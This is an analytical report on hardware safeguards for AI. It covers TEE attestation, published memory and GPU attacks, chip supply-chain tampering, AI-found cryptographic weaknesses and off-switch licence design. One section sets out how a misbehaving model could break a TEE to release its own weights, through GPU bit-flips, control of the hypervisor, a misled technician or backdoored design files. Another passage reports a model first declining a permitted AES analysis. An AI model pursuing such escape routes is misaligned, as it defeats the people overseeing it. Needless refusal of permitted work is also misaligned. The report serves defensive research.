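Most hardware safeguards for AI are still designs, so nobody can test them by trying to break them. The nearest substitute already on sale is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that protects a program from everyone else with access to the machine, including its owner. A hospital could use one to analyse patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. The industry calls this confidential computing.

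The processor keeps other software out of the sealed area and encrypts whatever the protected program stores in memory chips outside the processor. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A customer needs evidence that a program is running in a real TEE and not in an imitation. Attestation provides it through a chain of signatures that starts with a secret in the chip. Asmussen, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *TeeM3*, call this starting point the root of trust. On Intel's servers, the chain works roughly like this:

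1. The factory gives each chip its own secret.
2. A small Intel program, itself running in a TEE, uses the secret to obtain a signing key. Intel issues a certificate stating that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The program uses the signing key to approve a second key, for everyday use.
4. When a customer asks for a report, the machine signs the hash of the protected program with the second key.
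5. The customer follows the signatures back to Intel and checks that the machine's security updates are current.

These TEEs originally covered only the main processor, but language models run mostly on GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia extended the protection to its Hopper chips, which include the H100. Data is encrypted as it travels between the GPU and the protected virtual machine. The GPU also signs its own report, so the customer has two reports to check.

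Outsiders can't easily examine Nvidia's part of the chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) reports that much of the software is inside the GPU or available only in compiled form. Data also moves between the two chips by several routes with different formats, which makes the system harder to analyse.

### Lending a model without revealing its weights

Suppose a company wants to let a foreign government run its model in the government's own data centre without handing over the weights. The company could send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation report.

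The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration of model lending, built with the start-up Mithril Security. The borrower could use the model without seeing its weights, while the lender received reliable usage figures and could switch the model off. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors with SGX. The institute warned that it might not be ready for use, partly because it was slow and some hardware attacks still had to be addressed.

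The borrower in this arrangement has the server in its own building and can open the case whenever it likes.

### Three attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the two.

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used a board that cost less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, it works on both Intel and AMD servers, needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attack could read and change memory protected by SGX.

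WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the traffic. SecurityWeek reported that this was enough to extract an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes, with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. Both attacks applied to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

The WireTap group then did the same on DDR5, the type of memory in newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the group again spent less than $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), which the server's owner already has.

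TEE.fail extracted Intel keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which allowed the researchers to forge reports for both SGX and TDX. It also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running an AI workload with no protection. They presented a forged Intel report alongside a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, so they didn't have to break the GPU.

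These attacks worked because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can't read the text but can see when a value repeats, and the pattern of repeats can reveal a key. Repeatability therefore weakens memory encryption, even though it makes a model's output easier to audit.

Intel accepted this weakness so that SGX could protect more memory. The earlier version for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version can protect 1 TB. Unlike the earlier version, the server version also can't detect when someone has put old data back in memory. To detect this, the processor needs something like a version number for each piece of memory, which means about 16 billion numbers for 1 TB in 64-byte pieces. These don't fit on the chip, so they have to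 go in outside memory, where they need protection too, and every extra check takes time.

### What one stolen key can do

An attestation key extracted from one server can sign reports for any number of other machines, including ones with no TEE.

Suppose inspectors rely on reports from 100,000 servers to confirm that none is running a forbidden program. If they check only that each report was signed with a key certified by Intel, an operator with one stolen key can forge all 100,000. Inspectors who also keep a list of the chips would notice that all the reports come from the same chip. The operator would then need to extract a key from every server it wanted to misuse.

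A list of cancelled keys gives much less protection to a lent model. The borrower needs only one false report, signed with a stolen key, to make the lender's system release the decryption key. The borrower can then copy the weights, and cancelling the stolen key afterwards doesn't get them back.

Some systems are also vulnerable because all their machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, whose machines all hold the same master key. They extracted a private key from one machine's TEE and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They did not need to forge an attestation report, so better protection for attestation keys would not have stopped them.

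### Why the makers call it out of scope

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel also declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for the two earlier attacks. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects those processors too. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the encryption in existing chips.

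The makers have a reasonable case for not using stronger encryption. They designed these products for data centres with guards and locked doors, where the likely attacker is a hacker or a rogue program. Intel had also described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Stronger encryption would use more memory or reduce speed for every customer, to stop an attack that most will never face.

However, some customers use the chips because they don't trust whoever runs the machine. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. Lending a model to an untrusted borrower and checking a rival's data centre are the same kind of use. For these uses, the makers' statements are as damaging as the attacks, since they confirm that the products were never meant to withstand physical tampering by the machine's owner.

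### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the missing check for old data. The researchers disclosed it in September 2026 in coordination with Intel and AMD. They built a small, cheap board that makes some writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. For example, if a program replaces "access allowed" with "access denied" and the write disappears, access remains allowed.

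The DDRop attack can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel's TDX it can also forge attestation reports. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 memory was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and can be installed in minutes. The attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

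Two other attacks on AMD processors need no physical device. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can leave important memory protections switched off while the start-up checks still pass. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how highly privileged software can recover data from inside the processor, including data from protected virtual machines. AMD assigned Skyfall a CVE. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) presents both as attacks by a dishonest cloud host. SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out such a host, so AMD can't dismiss these attacks as it dismissed the interposers.

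Researchers also caused faults in the memory of Nvidia graphics cards. Their technique, Rowhammer, accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* dates the first success on a graphics card to 2025. The improved GDDRHammer attack caused 129 bit flips per memory bank.

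GeForge used such flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, to take full control of the host computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) relays the researchers' claim that GeForge and GDDRHammer could both do the same through an RTX 6000, a professional card. *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that a third attack, GPUBreach, works even when the computer restricts which parts of its memory the card can reach.

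These attacks broke the separation between a program on the card and the rest of the computer, but not attestation. The attacker needs to run a program on the card but doesn't need physical access to it. The affected cards use GDDR6 memory. The H100 and similar AI chips use a different type, so these results don't show that the same attacks would work on them.

### Tampering before the chip arrives

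An attacker may not need to touch the server, because the chain of trust begins in the factory. Anyone who copied the chips' secrets during manufacture could sign reports that appear to come from those chips. An attacker could also make hidden changes to the circuit, called hardware Trojans. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that these are mostly a risk during design and early manufacture.

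Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the ways to detect tampering from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite this finding as a reason to avoid jointly trusted processors, list three of the attacks that a highly capable adversary could use:

- **A malicious ready-made circuit.** Chip designers buy standard parts of a design from other companies, and one of these parts could contain a back door.
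- **Altered transistors.** Tiny amounts of added impurities determine how a transistor conducts. Changing them can change what a circuit does while its layout looks normal.
- **A swapped die.** Someone replaces a piece of silicon when the factory assembles the chip package.

No update can repair any of these once the chip is in use. They also occur at different stages, so a check that catches one can miss the others. Reviewing the design files might reveal the back door, but it would not show whether someone later altered the transistors or swapped the die.

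Altered transistors also weaken the plan to protect Petrie's off-switch by taking apart a sample of 300 chips, because the plan depends on inspectors recognising the altered chips. If their photographs reveal only one in ten of the altered chips they examine, the chance of catching the sabotage in his example falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. They would need to take apart about 3,000 chips to restore the 95 per cent chance.

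Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also propose having neutral organisations carry out the checks, and ways to share the necessary data without exposing company secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests placing inspectors and cameras in chip factories and comparing a few randomly chosen chips with the approved design. It estimates that factory inspections could be ready in less than a year. These inspections would be most useful against hasty or large-scale tampering, and least useful against a state that runs the factory and has years to prepare.

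### Guards, inspectors and separate hardware

The quickest defence against interposers is to keep attackers away from the server. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to require evidence that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors from an approved list. Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes access controls and guards a prerequisite for its design. Guards are effective when a company protects its own model in its own building, but if a government borrows the model, they must not work for that government.

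Attestation alone can't establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that redirect a connection, so that the customer checks a legitimate server but sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

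Occasional inspections are a poor defence against an attack that is quick and leaves no trace. If an inspector arrives at a random time each week and stays for an hour, the chance of overlapping with a single 45-minute attack is about 1 per cent. Cameras that record continuously, or seals that show whether anyone has opened the server, would do much better.

Additional hardware could do more to replace guards for an off-switch than for attestation. Petrie's many independent circuits make an off-switch harder to defeat, and most of them contain no secret to steal. They help less with attestation because one stolen key is enough to defeat it. A second report from another chip helps only if it is linked to the same machine. That link was missing when TEE.fail reused an Nvidia report.

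*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes a new protective layer for the back of the silicon. The layer doesn't protect against an interposer, which attaches to the wires between the chip and its memory. To block an interposer, a sealed enclosure like flexHEG's would have to contain the memory as well as the chip.

Asmussen and colleagues move the isolation into a separate component. In their prototype, TeeM3, each processor core or accelerator connects to the rest of the system through a small unit that controls what the core or accelerator can access. A protected program gets a core to itself, so flaws that leak data between programs on the same core don't affect it. The design also cuts the amount of software a user has to trust by a factor of 3.4.

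However, TeeM3 would not have stopped most of the attacks described here. Its threat model excludes Rowhammer, and it excludes physical attacks unless a manufacturer adds memory encryption. It is intended for robots, cars and medical devices, not data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes security features built into AI chips among its six layers of verification, and it also discusses separate verification hardware. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid changing a chip's security features, because a change can delay or alter the whole product. The paper predicts that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair. A separate device is easier to inspect and replace, but it must still be kept in a guarded room.

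### What a model could do without hands

A TEE protects the program inside it from the machine's owner and places no limits on the program's own behaviour. If that program is a misbehaving model, the encryption may even make it harder for the owner to see what the model is doing. But a model might still want to break a TEE, for example to read another program's secrets or to get its own weights released to an unmonitored machine. Some of the attacks would require a human accomplice:

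| Attack | What the attacker needs to control | What someone must do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop | The server's software | Fit a board between processor and memory |
| Mior, Skyfall | The server's most privileged software | Nothing |
| GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach | A program on an affected graphics card | Nothing |
| Malicious ready-made circuit | A design file | Nothing |
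| Altered transistors, swapped die | A step in manufacture | Work inside a factory |

The graphics-card attacks require the least access. A model that only answers questions doesn't choose which instructions its GPU runs, but many AI agents can write and run programs, and some of these programs use a GPU. Mior and Skyfall require much more access, because the attacker must control the hypervisor. A model confined to a virtual machine would first have to break out, but an agent that a cloud company uses to manage its servers might have that control from the start.

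An interposer attack requires little physical work. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff among the people who could carry one out. A model that already controlled the server's software would need one technician for a few minutes, and the technician might think that installing the board was an ordinary repair. Identity checks would not stop an authorised technician, but requiring two people to inspect every new part might.

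Attacks that require physical access today may soon be possible with software alone. In August 2026, researchers at the universities of Birmingham and Durham showed that software can rewrite the configuration data on several consumer memory modules, so that the computer detects more memory than it has. This defeats some of the strongest protections in Windows 11. In Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*, Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, says that earlier attacks of this kind needed a screwdriver and physical access, but this one "just needs a script." University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* notes that some motherboards have a setting that blocks the rewriting. The attack was on personal computers, not on server TEEs.

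An AI model could also tamper with a chip's design without physically handling the hardware, because the design is a set of files. A model that helps engineers write those files could insert a back door, though the chip might not be in use for years, and reviewers could find the change in the meantime.

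## The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026

The known attacks on trusted hardware all require access to a memory slot, a server's software or a factory, but an attack on the mathematics of a signature scheme needs only the public key, which anyone can read. In 2026, AI models found new attacks on several cryptographic schemes, including some that protect the internet today.

### Why people trust a signature scheme

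Nobody has proved that any signature scheme in use is secure. People trust a scheme because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. RSA, published in 1978 as the first fully practical scheme, has a public key that contains the product of two secret primes. Anyone can factor 77 into 7 × 11, but a typical RSA number has 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, but nobody has built one.

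SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the security researcher Steven Bellovin, notes that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. That figure overstates the effort, since they had no electronic computers for the first 270 years. Newer schemes have been studied for much less time. SIKE, a candidate for the US post-quantum standards (which are meant to resist quantum computers), turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

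An unconditional proof that a public-key scheme is secure would also prove that P does not equal NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Anyone can quickly check a guessed private key against the public key, so if P equals NP, there is a fast way to find every private key. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

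Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He then raised it to 96 per cent when both companies proved an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture on 23 November. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not guarantee that any particular cryptographic scheme is secure. It would show that the hardest problems in NP have no fast general solution, but factoring may not be among them.

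An algorithm that is fast in theory can also be useless in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time to solve certain puzzles with yes-or-no variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's model refuted it in October. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm just tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle a computer could store.

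### What a security proof shows

Security proofs in cryptography are conditional. They show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve another problem that people believe is hard.

A simplified version of a scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979 shows how this works. The public key is the product of two secret primes, say 77. Arithmetic wraps around at 77 as it does at 12 on a clock, so 9 × 9 = 81 counts as 4. A valid signature on a number is its square root. Suppose someone builds a machine that forges signatures without knowing the primes. Its owner can use it to find them:

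1. The owner secretly picks a number, say 2, and squares it to get 4.
2. The owner asks the machine for a signature on 4. With wrap-around arithmetic, 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75.
3. If the machine returns 9, the difference from 2 is 7, which is one of the primes. If it returns 68, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77.
4. If it returns 2 or 75, the owner learns nothing and tries another number. The machine can't tell which root the owner started from, so each attempt works half the time.

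Any machine that can forge can therefore also factor, so if factoring is hard, forging is too. If somebody later finds a fast way to factor, the proof will still be correct, but the scheme will no longer protect anything.

The assumption behind a security proof can also lose support while people keep citing the proof. In a 2012 paper, Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a problem closely related to the one behind two of today's post-quantum standards. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objects on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that the proof assumes certain problems on "ideal lattices" are hard, and that no expert today would recommend relying on that assumption.

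### July: HAWK and a shortened AES

HAWK, a candidate for a further round of US post-quantum signature standards, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported in July that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person supervising the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

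The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited, which reduces the number of possibilities an attacker must search. For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, the search would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years.

The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work to break HAWK-512 is now 2^108, down from 2^150, and for HAWK-1024 it is 2^182, down from 2^288. Doubling the key size would therefore restore the lost security, but HAWK would lose much of its appeal, which was its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement, though Qtonic Quantum notes that they had known about the attack since June. No product used HAWK, and the attack doesn't transfer to the other post-quantum candidates.

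The other July result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the safety margin. Claude at first declined to look for improvements on the grounds that AES was too well studied, but after some encouragement it made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. It does not affect full AES or the off-switch blocks that Petrie would base on AES-256, which has 14 rounds.

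The HAWK result is stronger evidence of what AI can do than the AES result, because anyone can run the attack on the small size of HAWK and recover a key. The AES attack is only theoretical, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

### November: a quantum algorithm for structured lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in hundreds. Describing an arbitrary 256-dimensional grid takes a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers. In a structured lattice, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the first with some signs changed, so 256 numbers are enough. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but the pattern may also help an attacker.

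The main US post-quantum standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA) both use structured lattices. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 increases the old attack from 2^1,024 steps to 2^2,048, but the new one only from 2^100 to 2^121.

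These formulas leave out fixed overhead, which is enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The new attack also gains its advantage as the size of each structured component grows, but the two standards keep that size at 256 and increase security by adding components.

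The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether any improved version will work against the real standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Its 21 members include Lyubashevsky and Peikert, two of the three authors whose proof Bernstein criticises, so the panel has expertise in lattices and also some personal stake in them.

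NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards but that earlier projections urgently needed to be re-evaluated. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These positions are compatible, because a scheme can be safe today and still be a doubtful choice for a circuit that nobody can change. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely than the attack to cause a security failure.

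Anthropic also looked for better attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes and better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, but found neither. The panel considers the lack of new quantum attacks meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices, which are less efficient than structured ones but may have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

### December: cryptography now in use

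On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Their joint statement, published by the NSA, said the threat was not "immediate and widespread". The NSA separately told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

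Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice results. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

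Outsiders therefore have no attack to examine, though there is some corroboration. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's cyber security agency, called the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed his agency, so this may not be an independent check. The companies' hurry is probably better evidence, because moving a migration forward by years is expensive.

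The NSA has asked operators to look for certain types of cryptography, and security researchers have tried to guess the affected algorithms from this guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that some widely used elliptic curves are weaker than experts thought. Elliptic curves are the basis of a newer family of signature schemes with shorter keys than RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, considers the same explanation, but also that the NSA may only be discouraging anything weaker than necessary. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them is on the current approved list for these networks.

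The guess matters for off-switches because Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. Nobody has confirmed that ECDSA is affected, so an engineer designing a chip in December 2026 would have to choose a scheme without knowing.

The secrecy may also make it harder to trust cryptographic schemes in the future. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted the labs' AI cryptography research, and argues that telling the labs to stop is unwise and won't work. If public attempts to break a scheme stop while secret ones continue, another year without a published attack will be much weaker evidence that the scheme is safe.

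### Keys and algorithms that nobody can change

A chip designer can wire the regulator's public key permanently into the silicon, so that neither an attacker nor the regulator can replace it. If a thief copies the private key, every chip with the matching public key will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip works.

A replaceable key solves this problem but doesn't help if the algorithm is broken, because a new key of the same type is vulnerable to the same attack. The chip then needs a new checking program, which is possible only if the check runs in firmware. Many existing devices lack this flexibility. Garrett notes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and one elliptic curve, P-256.

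A chip with changeable firmware must accept only signed updates, as in Petrie's 2024 design. If the updates use the same signature scheme as the licences, a mathematical attack on that scheme defeats both. A forged update is also more dangerous than a forged licence, because it could remove the lock or shut down other people's chips, while a forged licence only keeps a chip running.

Each update could introduce a new scheme for checking the next one, but the first check has to be in the chip from the start, so it is the best place to use a cautious scheme, even if its signatures are larger. According to Stern (2026), the NSA's approved list names two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, specifically for signing software and firmware.

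### A fleet that loses its signature scheme in year two

Suppose a million AI chips enter service together and should last five years. Each has 1,000 licence-checking blocks, and all of them contain the same public key. At the end of year two, someone discovers how to calculate the regulator's private key with $10 million of computing.

1. The attacker performs the calculation once, using only the public key.
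2. A stolen chip produces its nonces as usual. The attacker signs a licence for each one.
3. Every block accepts its licence. The nonces are fresh, the counters are correct and no tamper sensor has detected anything, because nobody has tampered with the chip.
4. The attacker repeats this on any other chip in the fleet at almost no extra cost.
5. The regulator can't cancel the key. If it stops signing licences, it halts only the honest owners.

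The regulator may not notice the forgery. Stolen chips were not requesting licences before, and an owner can hide the forgery by continuing to request real licences.

Garrett argues that a weak algorithm is tolerable in a security chip as long as breaking it mathematically costs more than physically extracting the key, which he estimates costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. This is a sensible test for a key that belongs to one device, but not for one that a million devices trust. If physically unlocking one chip costs $10,000, unlocking a million costs $10 billion. The mathematical attack unlocks them all for $10 million, or $10 a chip. Giving each batch of 10,000 chips its own key, as Petrie suggests for other reasons, would raise the total to $1 billion until someone improved the attack.

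Replacing the chips takes years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Suppose it takes one year, and factories then replace half a million chips a year for two years. The fleet had 3 million chip-years of use left when the scheme failed. The old chips account for 1 million of those before the new design is ready and another 1 million during the replacement, so the lock doesn't work for two thirds of the remaining chip-years. Stolen chips keep the broken lock because thieves won't return them.

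If the firmware can be updated and the update signature is still secure, the regulator could send out a new scheme within days. An owner who could already forge licences would have no reason to install it, so the update has to arrive before the attack becomes practical. With enough warning, the regulator could make licence renewal depend on installing the update, as flexHEG would. Disclosing a weakness privately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, is meant to provide this kind of warning. The updated chips must also stop accepting the old signatures because, as Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only when no vulnerable key remains trusted.

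### Choosing a replacement

| Remedy | What a forger would have to do | Main drawback in a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice signatures (ML-DSA) | Solve a structured-lattice problem | Signatures of 2.4 to 4.6 KB, compared with 64 bytes for a common form of ECDSA |
| Hash-based signatures (LMS, XMSS) | Defeat a hash function | The signer must never use a one-time key twice |
| Two schemes, both required | Break both | Losing either private key stops the chip |
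| Shared secrets | Steal the secret | Anyone who can check a licence can also forge one |

ML-DSA is the standard choice for general use, and the December weaknesses don't affect it. But its security depends on the kind of lattice that the November algorithm exploits, so it would be risky as the only scheme in a circuit that nobody can change.

The simplest hash-based scheme signs a single bit. The signer picks two random secrets and publishes their hashes as the public key. The signer then reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the public key. Forging the other bit would require recovering its secret from the published hash. A 256-bit message needs 256 pairs of secrets. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version and combine many one-time keys under a single short public key.

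Relying on a hash function adds no new hardness assumption, because ordinary signature schemes also hash the message before signing it and fail if the hash function does. Hash functions have less mathematical structure to exploit than factoring or lattices. In its July tests, Anthropic improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten.

Reusing a one-time key breaks its security, because signing both a 0 and a 1 with the same pair reveals both secrets. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies of the signing keys, but this makes reuse easier, since two copies could use the same one-time key. The risk is manageable for firmware, which needs few signatures. Signing every licence separately would take far more, up to 3.65 trillion over five years for a fleet of this size. The authoriser could instead collect all the nonces twice a day, hash them in pairs,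 hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, then sign only that hash. This would take 3,650 signatures over five years. Each block would receive the signature and 30 hashes (960 bytes) to show that its own nonce was included.

Attestation is harder because the chip itself has to sign, and an attacker who reset the chip's memory could make it reuse a one-time key. Another US standard, SLH-DSA, also uses hashes and avoids this danger, but its signatures are 8 to 50 KB.

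Requiring signatures from two schemes protects the chip if either scheme unexpectedly fails. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing within five years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the same AI models are attacking every scheme at once. A chip that accepts either signature is less secure than a chip with one scheme, because the chance that at least one of the two fails is 19 per cent under the same assumptions. Combining RSA with elliptic curves would be especially weak, because a large quantum computer would break both. Requiring both signatures for every block would also be safer than assigning half the blocks to each scheme, which would let an attacker who broke one scheme unlock half the chip.

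The remaining option, used in Petrie's block without cryptography, is a secret that no calculation can reveal, so advances in mathematics do not affect it. However, losing the authoriser's file of secrets (1.25 TB for this fleet) would be as dangerous as losing the one for Petrie's AES blocks. Shared secrets are also unsuitable for a treaty, because an inspector who could check another country's licences could also forge them.

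Hash-based signatures are probably the best choice for a licence lock, with ML-DSA as a second required signature where there is room. Attestation would more likely combine ML-DSA with SLH-DSA.

### The migration deadlines

Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that a June executive order requires important US systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. An AI chip that enters service in early 2027 and lasts five years would still be running at the 2031 signature deadline.

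It makes sense to change encryption first, because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted model today and decrypt it years later, whereas a signature forged years later can't unlock a scrapped chip. But encryption usually runs in software, which operators can update, while a chip's licence checker may be part of the circuit, so the decision about signatures has to come before manufacture. The NSA warns that buyers who leave quantum resistance out may face "costly hardware replacement".

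## What greater AI capability does to each kind of guarantee

An AI chip that enters service in 2027 may still be running in 2032, with models far more capable than any that existed when engineers designed it. Some hardware safeguards that control today's models will fail against much smarter ones, but others will not, depending largely on what the hardware has to decide. The common objection that hardware safeguards don't scale with capability is therefore only partly right.

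### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. The answer is often obvious, but it can be extremely hard to find. For example, a program could try one combination of positive whole numbers after another and stop if it finds a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2. It would never stop, but proving this took mathematicians more than 350 years because it required proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

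In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a predictor existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist.

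Henry Rice extended the result in the 1950s. No program can settle a question about the behaviour of every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether running another program will hurt people.
2. Take any harmless calculation, T, and write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful.
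3. The new program hurts people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, because it could run any program.

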